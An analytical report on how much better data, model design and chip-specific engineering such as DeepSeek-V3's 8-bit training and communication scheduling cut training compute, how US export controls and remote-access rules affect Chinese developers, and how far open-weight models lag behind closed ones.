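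In his Epoch AI essay, Ho calculates that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, since the models came out almost six years apart. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

Millidge said he was relying on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. He proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, which is close to what Patel and Han did a year later. Their results support his view that data contributed more than model design, but don't show that data explains the published rates. A threefold yearly gain would compound to 729× over six years, while Patel and Han measured 12× for data. The difference could come from synthetic and expert-written text, which Millidge emphasises and they left out, or from methods whose gains appear only in larger runs.

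Ho and colleagues based their threefold rate on loss rather than benchmark scores. A dataset full of mathematics exercises might greatly raise benchmark scores without helping a model predict an encyclopedia article. Better data is therefore a more natural explanation for rates based on benchmarks, such as Scher's, than for the threefold rate.

Ho also doubts that data explains all of the progress, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. He thinks better data and scale-dependent methods both play an important part, though he is not convinced the numbers add up for either.

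Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on model design mattered little. They think its main benefit was making much larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into the chips' memory. A test at 10^19 FLOP misses most of that benefit, but it is more representative for a small developer, which has no such runs to stabilise.

### Olmo 3's sixfold saving

The sixfold token saving mentioned earlier comes from comparing Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size, which it nearly matched. The table compares the improved Olmo 3.1 with Qwen3.

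| Benchmark | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1% | 37.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3% | 90.2% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 57.5% | 67.3% |

Epoch AI treats the sixfold figure as an upper bound because distillation also contributed to Olmo 3, so data curation alone probably saved less. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* explains that the team built its reasoning data on public collections such as OpenThoughts3, and later trained the model to prefer answers from Qwen3 32B to those from a much smaller Qwen model. Qwen3 32B, which Olmo 3 was trying to match, was therefore also one of its teachers, and the sixfold figure excludes the compute that went into Qwen3.

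Language coverage probably accounts for some of the difference too. The Olmo team kept only English web pages, while Alibaba designed Qwen3 to work in more than 100 languages. Tokens in other languages would do little to raise scores on English tests, so some of the saving comes from training a model with a narrower purpose.

Other efficiency claims about the Olmo models also don't isolate the effect of data. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) reports that the previous generation matched Qwen2.5 32B at a third of the training cost, but the two models differed in more than their data. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 2.5 times as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. That figure is based on chip hours per token, so it reflects training speed, not how much the model learned from each token. Architecture can also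 reduce the number of tokens needed, as when Ai2 later trained Olmo Hybrid on the same data mix as Olmo 3 with a different model design and it needed substantially less text for the same performance.

### What synthetic text costs to produce

Synthetic text moves some of the compute from training the new model to running the model that writes the text. In the formula 6 × N × D, about two of the six operations per parameter process a token, and the other four adjust the model. A model that rewrites a page reads the original and writes a version of about the same length, which takes about four operations per parameter for each token of finished text. Rewriting a whole dataset with a model as large as the new one would therefore take about two-thirds as much compute as training on it.

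Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or $2.6 million at the prices used earlier. This is close to the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues calculate for 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which includes post-training but not earlier research. Rewriting all the text with a model of that size would add about $1.7 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text one token at a time. Rewriting would save money only if it cut the tokens needed by more than about 40%, unless the developer reused the text for several models.

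A small amount of synthetic text is much cheaper. The Olmo team had Qwen3 rewrite web pages about mathematics into a dataset of 5.6 billion tokens. Generating that much text with a 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $1,600. Further training on the rewritten text raised the Olmo model's score on the MATH competition problems by 18.5 points, although this figure also includes the effect of the extra training. A university group could afford to do the same for one skill but not for an entire pre-training dataset.

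### Public datasets and private data

Anyone can benefit from public data. Ai2 released its cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens, the final mixtures, its software, and samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for groups that can run only small experiments. A developer that starts from these files doesn't have to repeat the filtering and deduplication.

Licence terms can keep developers from using existing datasets. The Olmo team could not use two strong ones, SwallowMath and SwallowCode, so it rebuilt both with other models. The rebuilt mathematics data worked slightly better than the original. The rebuilt code data raised a programming score by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original, though the gap closed when the team used more of the rebuilt data.

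Small developers should benefit more than large ones from strict filtering, because they need less text and can be choosier. The table compares the amount of text a training run would use under Chinchilla scaling, at about 20 tokens per parameter, with the size of Ai2's pool.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens needed | Share of Ai2's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 9 billion | 0.18 trillion | 2% |
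| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 200% |

A developer with 10^22 FLOP could train on only the best 2% of the pool. One with 10^26 FLOP would run out of text even if it kept everything, and would have to repeat text, accept poorer sources or generate more. Leading companies need even more text than the table suggests. Patel and Han note that these companies train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than this ratio recommends, so that a smaller model can reach the same ability and cost less to run. Patel and Han also suggest that a large model can learn from poor text without much harm because it has spare capacity. This fits the study mentioned earlier, in which filtering became less useful as compute rose.

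Expert-written data, by contrast, is expensive. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, about seven times what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. Millidge believes that most of this revenue came from large AI laboratories. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. Some of these environments are close copies of websites such as Airbnb or Amazon, where a model can practise the tasks a customer would do.

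Millidge thinks that spending on data may be growing as fast as spending on compute, about three- to fourfold a year, but says he lacks the figures to claim it. If he is right, money would become a larger obstacle for small developers, since a private dataset helps only the companies that hold it. Distillation can pass on some of the dataset's value, because a model that has learned from expert answers will write similar answers for any customer.

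### Narrow skills, leaked tests and repeated training

Better data usually helps with particular tasks more than others. When the Olmo team optimised its mixture for mathematics, programming or general questions, the model improved most in the area the team had chosen. The final mixture of code contained more Python and less Java, and improved results on all but two programming benchmarks. A developer with little compute can choose data this way to build a strong specialist model cheaply. But this specialisation can lead someone who needs other skills to overestimate the model.

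Training on synthetic data can come close to training for the test, as it did with one Olmo dataset. The Olmo team generated 100 problems similar to each of the 7,500 practice problems published with the MATH benchmark. A model trained further on these new problems gained 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 points on GSM8K, a different set of mathematics problems, so at least some of the skill carried over. A comparable gain in an unrelated field would be much less likely.

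Test questions can also end up in the training text, which makes a model's score unreliable. The Olmo team developed a tool to remove benchmark questions from its midtraining data, and kept four benchmarks out of its development decisions as a check. Ettinger and colleagues warn that many studies of reinforcement learning start from models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. They cite research in which meaningless rewards improved scores as much as correct ones, which can happen if the model has already seen the test.

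Training repeatedly on model-written text has a different risk, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in one out of every million documents, and a model that has learned the true frequencies writes a million new ones. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If so, a model trained only on those documents cannot learn it, and each further generation can lose more. Rare knowledge disappears first, and common phrases and opinions make up a growing share of the text.

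Developers can avoid the worst of this by keeping the original text and adding synthetic text to it. Rewriting existing documents is also safer than generating text from scratch, because each new document starts from one that a person wrote. The Olmo team largely followed both practices, though its thinking traces and many of its exercises came directly from other models.

It is less clear how far synthetic text can extend a fixed supply of good data. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were different selections from the same web archive, and developers can only select from it more carefully up to a point. Patel and Han did not test whether generating new text from a small, high-quality collection works better than training on that collection several times. They consider this question important because progress in pre-training could stall if the gains from synthetic text prove small.

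## Can software make up for restricted chips?

Better data lets a developer train on fewer tokens, and better engineering can cut the chip time each token takes. The engineering gains matter most to developers who can't buy the chips they want. US export rules have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since October 2022, and Nvidia designed weaker versions to sell there. Each version had a different weakness, so Chinese engineers needed different software to work around it.

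### What each chip lacked

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, says its chip rules aim to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. The October 2022 rules covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has less than half the link speed.

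BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules a year later by restricting chips with high computing performance even if their links were slow, which ended H800 sales. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fast links and plenty of memory but only about 15% of the H100's computing speed. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers under licence. The table gives the chips' listed specifications.

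| Chip | Peak speed with 16-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | Link to chips in the same server (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Main limit for a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 80 | Not for sale |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 80 | Moving data between chips |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 96 | Arithmetic |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 141 | Number of licensed chips |

Engineers using H800s have to keep the chips busy while data moves slowly between them, whereas those using H20s have to reduce the arithmetic itself, because it takes nearly seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100. The H20 is better suited to running a model than to training one, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading from memory rather than doing arithmetic. The H200 has no comparable weakness, so a company with too few H200s needs to make the whole training run smaller, like any other developer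 short of compute.

### Fewer operations per token

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The mixture-of-experts design saved the most compute. In most of V3's layers, a router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, and one additional expert processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

Training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token, takes 2,448 billion. This saving makes up for having slow chips or too few of them. DeepSeek had too few. Its network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but the company deployed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

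A mixture-of-experts model wastes chips if its router keeps choosing the same experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, the adjustment goes down for overloaded experts and up for underused ones.

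The design also requires a lot of communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the data for each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the computation. Mixture of experts therefore reduced the arithmetic but relied more on the links between chips, which were the H800's weak point.

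### Hiding the slow links

DeepSeek dealt with the slow links mainly by sending one batch of data while the chip calculated on another. If computation and communication each take one second, overlapping them completely cuts the total from two seconds to one. The team also avoided splitting individual matrix calculations across chips, a common technique that depends on fast links within a server.

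Its scheduling method, DualPipe, also reduced the time that chips spend waiting for work. DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages, each on its own group of chips, and text passes through them as on an assembly line. Later stages wait for the first text to arrive, and earlier stages run out of work at the end. In the usual method, the idle time is

(S − 1) × (F + B)

where S is the number of stages, F is the time a stage takes to process a batch, and B is the time it takes to work out how to adjust the model. DualPipe sends text in from both ends and reorders the steps, which reduces the idle time to

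(S/2 − 1) × (P + B − 3W)

Here P is the time for an overlapping pair of F and B steps, and W is the part of B that calculates the changes to the parameters. Suppose F is 1, B is 2, W is 1 and P is 3, which assumes that overlapping saves no time. With 16 stages, the usual method wastes 45 units of time and DualPipe wastes 14. But DualPipe has to keep two copies of the parameters in memory.

DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Links inside an H800 server carry about 160 GB/s in each direction in practice, while each chip's connection to other servers carries about 40 GB/s. If a token's eight experts were in eight other servers, a chip would send the token's data over the slower network eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers, so the data travels once to each server and then reaches the right chips over the faster internal links.

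DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each H800 (15%) for moving data. To control them closely enough, its engineers wrote some of the communication code in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia chips. The company also used hardware to compensate for the slower internal links, fitting every server with eight fast network cards.

### Smaller numbers

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed and halves the memory each number takes. It also sent some data between chips in 8-bit form, which halved that traffic. Using 8-bit numbers therefore helps with slow arithmetic, small memory and slow links, though it can make training less accurate.

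One source of error is that an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so software has to scale each table of numbers to fit. If a whole table is scaled together, one very large value shrinks all the others, and the small ones lose detail. DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups so that an extreme value would affect only its own group. It used groups of 128 for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the model's parameters.

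The H800 also loses precision when it multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the results, because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with random matrices, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software copied the total into a more precise part of the chip after every 128 multiplications. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the loss with 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

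### A smaller memory of the text

DeepSeek's fourth technique, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model writes text. To choose each new token, a model uses the earlier ones, and it stores a record of each to avoid recalculating it. In the standard design, every layer has many attention heads, which track different kinds of connection between tokens, and each head stores two lists of numbers per token.

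V3 has 61 layers, 128 heads in each layer and 128 numbers in each list. At two bytes per number, the standard design would need

61 × 128 × (128 + 128) × 2 = 3,997,696 bytes

or about 4 MB for every token. V3 instead stores a single compressed list of 512 numbers in each layer and rebuilds the full lists from it when it needs them. A further 64 numbers record the token's position. The total is

61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes

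or about 70 KB, which is 57 times smaller.

The practical benefit is smaller than that ratio, because most developers had already abandoned the standard design. In Llama 3.1 405B, groups of heads share their lists, and the model needs 516 KB per token. V3 needs about a seventh as much. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3's record takes up about 9 GB. Llama's takes up about 66 GB, which would fill most of an H800's memory for one user.

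Latent attention reduces the memory a chip needs and the time it spends reading from memory, but it doesn't help with the H800's slow links to other chips. It is of little use in pre-training, when the model reads existing text and doesn't need the record that latent attention compresses. It matters more in reinforcement learning, when the model has to write very large numbers of answers. DeepSeek had already used the technique in V2, V3's predecessor.

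### 2.8 million hours against 31 million

Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta reported about 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model did better than any other open-weight base model, including Llama's.

Most of this difference arises because V3 needed less arithmetic, not because DeepSeek used its chips better. V3's pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens at about 250 billion operations each and took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, or about 390 trillion useful operations per chip each second. Llama 3.1 405B covered about 15.6 trillion tokens at 2,448 billion operations each, which gives about 340 trillion. DeepSeek therefore got only about 12% more useful work out of each chip than Meta did.

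In theory, 8-bit arithmetic could have given DeepSeek a much larger advantage, but running a mixture-of-experts model over slow links probably offset most of it. Without the communication software, though, DeepSeek's chips could have spent up to half their time waiting. The chip-specific engineering brought the H800 to about the level Meta reached with unrestricted chips, and the tenfold saving came from the model design.

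If arithmetic speed were the limit, DeepSeek would have needed just over a year to do the same training on 2,048 H20s, compared with under two months on the H800s. Scheduling can recover the time a chip spends waiting, but it can't make the chip calculate faster than its peak speed.

### What the published cost leaves out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives V3's training cost as $5.576 million, assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour. DeepSeek says this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

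The 8-bit trials alone took substantial compute. One of them used a model about the size of V2, which takes 155 billion operations per token. Training it on a trillion tokens, once with 8-bit numbers and once with 16-bit numbers for comparison, would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly a twelfth of the final run. DeepSeek also trained V3's final stage partly on the outputs of an early R1 model, and the 5,000 H800-hours listed for post-training exclude the compute used to train that model.

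A rental price spreads the cost of equipment over many users, but DeepSeek needed its own cluster. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network alone for a cluster of 2,048 chips costs about $9 million, more than the published cost of the training run.

Denain and Wu's figures for MiniMax and Zhipu give a rough idea of the research costs. If V3's final run took up a similar share of DeepSeek's research compute spending, the total would be about $25 million to $45 million, but this is only illustrative because DeepSeek's share may have been very different. The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of what it would cost an equally skilled team to repeat the run with finished software, but it greatly understates the cost of developing that software and designing the model.

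### Techniques that help everyone

Zhao and colleagues argue that designing models and hardware together lets smaller teams compete on more equal terms. That depends on which techniques the leading developers can also use. The table separates the part of each DeepSeek technique that works on any chip from the part that engineers would have to redo for a different chip.

| Technique | Works on other chips | Depends on the chip or network |
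|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | The design and the load balancing | The four-server limit |
| Communication scheduling | Overlapping communication with computation | PTX code, and the 20 blocks reserved for moving data |
| 8-bit training | Scaling numbers in small groups | The workaround for the H800's 14-bit totals |
| Latent attention | The whole design | Fast code for each type of chip |

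The general techniques account for most of the saving, and they were never exclusive to DeepSeek. Google researchers had developed large mixture-of-experts models years earlier, and *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists models from Mistral and Alibaba that use the design. Nvidia's chips had supported 8-bit training for some time, but no developer had released a large open-weight model trained that way before V3. Leading companies rarely describe their methods, so they may have been using some of these techniques already.

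Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower, and the follower's chips lose half their time waiting for data. Software that kept those chips working through all the waits would cut the leader's effective advantage from 20× to 10×, but as with copied methods, the gap in chip numbers would remain. Mixture of experts might even widen the leader's advantage, because it helps more in larger training runs.

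Newer hardware also makes some chip-specific work unnecessary. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H800, can scale numbers in small groups without special software, while a company that still uses H800s has to maintain its workaround.

The access effect is much stronger. DeepSeek published its software for 8-bit arithmetic and for communication between experts, so other developers don't have to write it. Very small groups can also run the finished model. Zhao and colleagues report that KTransformers can run the full V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server costing about $10,000. Such a machine couldn't pre-train V3, but a university could use it to study the model or generate small amounts of training data.

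### Moving to Huawei's chips

Chinese developers can avoid US restrictions by using chips made in China, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. That means replacing much of the software under the model. According to *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascend chips, each core of an Ascend 910B2 has one unit for multiplying matrices and two for simpler operations on lists of numbers, and engineers program the chip in AscendC, Huawei's version of C++. Code written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, won't run on Ascend chips, and neither will the PTX instructions that DeepSeek used for V3.

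Developers who switch to Huawei's Ascend chips don't have to rewrite all their code, because a Huawei plug-in for PyTorch, the most widely used tool for building models, translates standard operations into Ascend ones. The remaining difficulty is the fast, specialised code. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running models on Ascend, reports that Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models to users, rewrites or overrides large parts of the original. Its features only partly match those of the Nvidia version, and the extent varies by release.

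DeepSeek designed its V4 models, which it previewed in April 2026, with both Nvidia and Ascend chips in mind. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that DeepSeek had tested its method for dividing experts among chips on both. The V4 paper, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), describes a single program that overlaps computation, communication and memory access for the experts. DeepSeek also wrote code in TileLang, a specialised programming language meant to make it quicker to write fast chip code.

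The published speed figures are for running V4, not for pre-training it. According to *DeepSeek V4*, in the newsletter zerofuturetech, the new expert software made the model 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and up to 1.96 times as fast in uses that most need quick responses. These figures compare the new software with older software on the same chip, so they don't show that an Ascend chip runs V4 as fast as an Nvidia chip. The newsletter also states that DeepSeek almost certainly pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips, but acknowledges that the paper doesn't confirm this.

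TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Huawei's Ascend chips and those of Cambricon, another Chinese company, supported V4 on the day of its release. Chips other than Nvidia's had usually taken months to support a new model. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that Nvidia's own software for running models worked poorly with V4 at first, and SemiAnalysis had to repair part of the launch code itself. AMD's software also performed poorly for the first few days. Even so, LMSYS (2026), which develops open-source software for running models, listed support for V4 on Nvidia, AMD and Ascend-type chips within days of the preview.

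### How much speed the move costs

The best public evidence on training comes from *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes how engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute gave V4-Pro further training on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time. The engineers measured utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that went into useful calculations for the model.

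Utilisation was 11.67% with the publicly available training recipe. It rose to 34.22% after the team reorganised how the chips shared the work, moved some tasks between Ascend chips and ordinary processors, and rewrote the slowest programs. The same chips did 2.93 times as much useful work, so a developer using the original recipe would need almost three times as many chips to finish in the same time.

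Communication took up 52% of the chips' working time before the improvements, but the causes were different from those DeepSeek had faced on the H800. Traffic between experts made up only about a seventh of the communication, because Huawei's cluster has fast links. Most of the delay came from combining partial results across chips and passing data between pipeline stages, so DeepSeek's H800 solution of routing tokens to fewer servers would have helped little.

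V4's sparse attention, which saves computation by looking back at only part of the earlier text, was another bottleneck. Excluding communication, it took about a quarter of the chips' time. The arithmetic units were mostly idle meanwhile, because the chip was busy finding and moving scattered data. A method that reduces the number of operations may therefore save much less time on a chip that handles irregular memory access poorly.

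The improved figure is close to the roughly 35% that the earlier calculation implies for Meta's H100s, measured against their 16-bit peak. This suggests that good software can recover most of the efficiency lost in the move to Ascend. But the chips have different peak speeds, so similar shares of peak don't mean similar speeds. The Shenzhen team also started from a finished model, so its results don't establish that a company could pre-train a model of V4's size on Ascend without more failures or delays.

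### Renting chips abroad

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, especially in Southeast Asia, which was easier than changing chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rules barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention rented computing power. Earlier BIS advice had also placed computing services outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

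On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule to restrict these rentals, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies worldwide and can also cover chips already installed in data centres (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

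The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes the same figure to TechCrunch.

If 750 chips ran at the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, they could pre-train V3 in about five months. V4-Pro was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula 6 × N × D, and the same chips would need about 14 months for that. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than a decade. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for sizeable experiments and for adapting existing models, but not for a frontier training run. If the compute needed for a fixed capability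 fell threefold in a year, the 14 months would become about five. A fixed hardware limit therefore becomes less restrictive as methods improve.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share computing resources or workloads. Renting smaller amounts of compute from unconnected data centres might therefore avoid it, though this would suit separate experiments better than one large training run. BIS can also require a licence by notifying a company directly.

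The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. In November, it was too early to measure the rule's effect on training. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a news report from the day of the announcement, predicted that the rule would hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

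Enforcement is also uncertain. BIS maintains that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but it had supported a bill to give it explicit authority over remote access. Companies could cite that support to challenge the rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia had already told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, and that advanced Blackwell chips had turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the United States suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

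If the rule works, Chinese developers will depend more on Ascend chips, their existing Nvidia stock and whatever H200s they can get under licence. Software gains would then be worth more to them, but those gains are limited. The Shenzhen team's 34% utilisation leaves room for at most another threefold improvement, and less in practice because no real training run reaches 100%. To go further, Chinese companies would need better model designs or more chips.

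## How far behind are developers with less compute?

Published methods, distillation, better data and chip-specific software should all shorten the time a follower needs to match a leader. Several groups measured this capability lag in 2026. Most compared open-weight models with closed ones, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model. The strongest open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, so the comparison is a reasonable but imperfect guide to developers with around a tenth of the leaders' compute. It is imperfect because open-weight developers and developers with that much compute only partly overlap.

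### How to calculate a lag in months

The simplest method takes an open-weight model's score on a test and looks for the first closed model that did as well:

lag = D − T

The lag is D − T, where D is the release date of the open-weight model and T is the earliest release date of any closed model that scored at least as high. For example, DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores as OpenAI's o1-preview, so the lag at those scores is the 4.3 months between their releases. In *How far behind are open models*, Håvard Tveit Ihle and colleagues (2026) repeated this calculation at many score levels on 17 benchmarks.

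A small difference in score can change a model's estimated lag a lot, because strong closed models come out at irregular intervals. Epoch AI gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, 148.2 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The first major closed model at that level was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so K2.5's lag is 5.7 months. If K2.5 had scored one point lower, it would have matched OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, and its lag would have been over nine months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.5 is 145 to about 155 points.

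The formula measures how long ago the frontier reached the open-weight model's level, which can differ from the time its developer needs to reach today's frontier. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with 51 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points, and nobody could know how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score. The calculation can include that gap only once one does.

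Some groups avoid the jumps between releases by fitting a smooth trend. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent désormais plus que 4,4 mois*, a French news report, says that Mozilla found the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight model could, or 12 hours compared with 7. If the closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, the lag is

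5.5 × log₂(12/7) ≈ 4.3 months

which is close to the 4.4 months Mozilla reported.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses a method from the analysis of school exams. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. CAISI applied this to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then drew trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models, and the lag is the distance in time between the lines.

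### Measurements from 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average, or about 7 points on its index. Its May 2026 estimate was four months and 8 points, for models released since January. The gap looks smaller in months than in points. Closed models took over eight months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the first closed model to reach a given score often far exceeds it, so the lag for that score is counted only from that model's release.

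*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was already below the frontier then.

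AISI therefore estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, giving less weight to the network exercises because it had fewer of them. The lag was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

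Later tests suggest that those jumps were hard to match. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved attacking a browser component, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so an open-weight model can now sometimes do what only a few closed models could do before.

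In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. The estimate covers only cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, although Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described it as a gap in general intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI used different tasks from AISI, so its estimate does not show that the lag has grown since AISI's tests.

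| Measurement | Date | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Capabilities Index | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Capabilities Index, since January | 4 |
| Ihle and colleagues | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Ihle and colleagues | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
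| Mozilla | September 2026 | Fit to METR's time horizons | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding furniture assembly from photos | about 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 |

Mozilla's figure agrees with Epoch AI's from May, but it may rest on few direct measurements of open-weight models. A commenter on Ihle and colleagues' post noted that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. That model, Kimi K2, had a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then over eight months old. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

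### Public and private tests

Ihle and colleagues compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones because leaked questions and tuning can raise scores on public tests. The comparison gave about 110 measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The best open-weight models performed like the best closed models from 8 to 10 months earlier on the private benchmarks, but the lag was only 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

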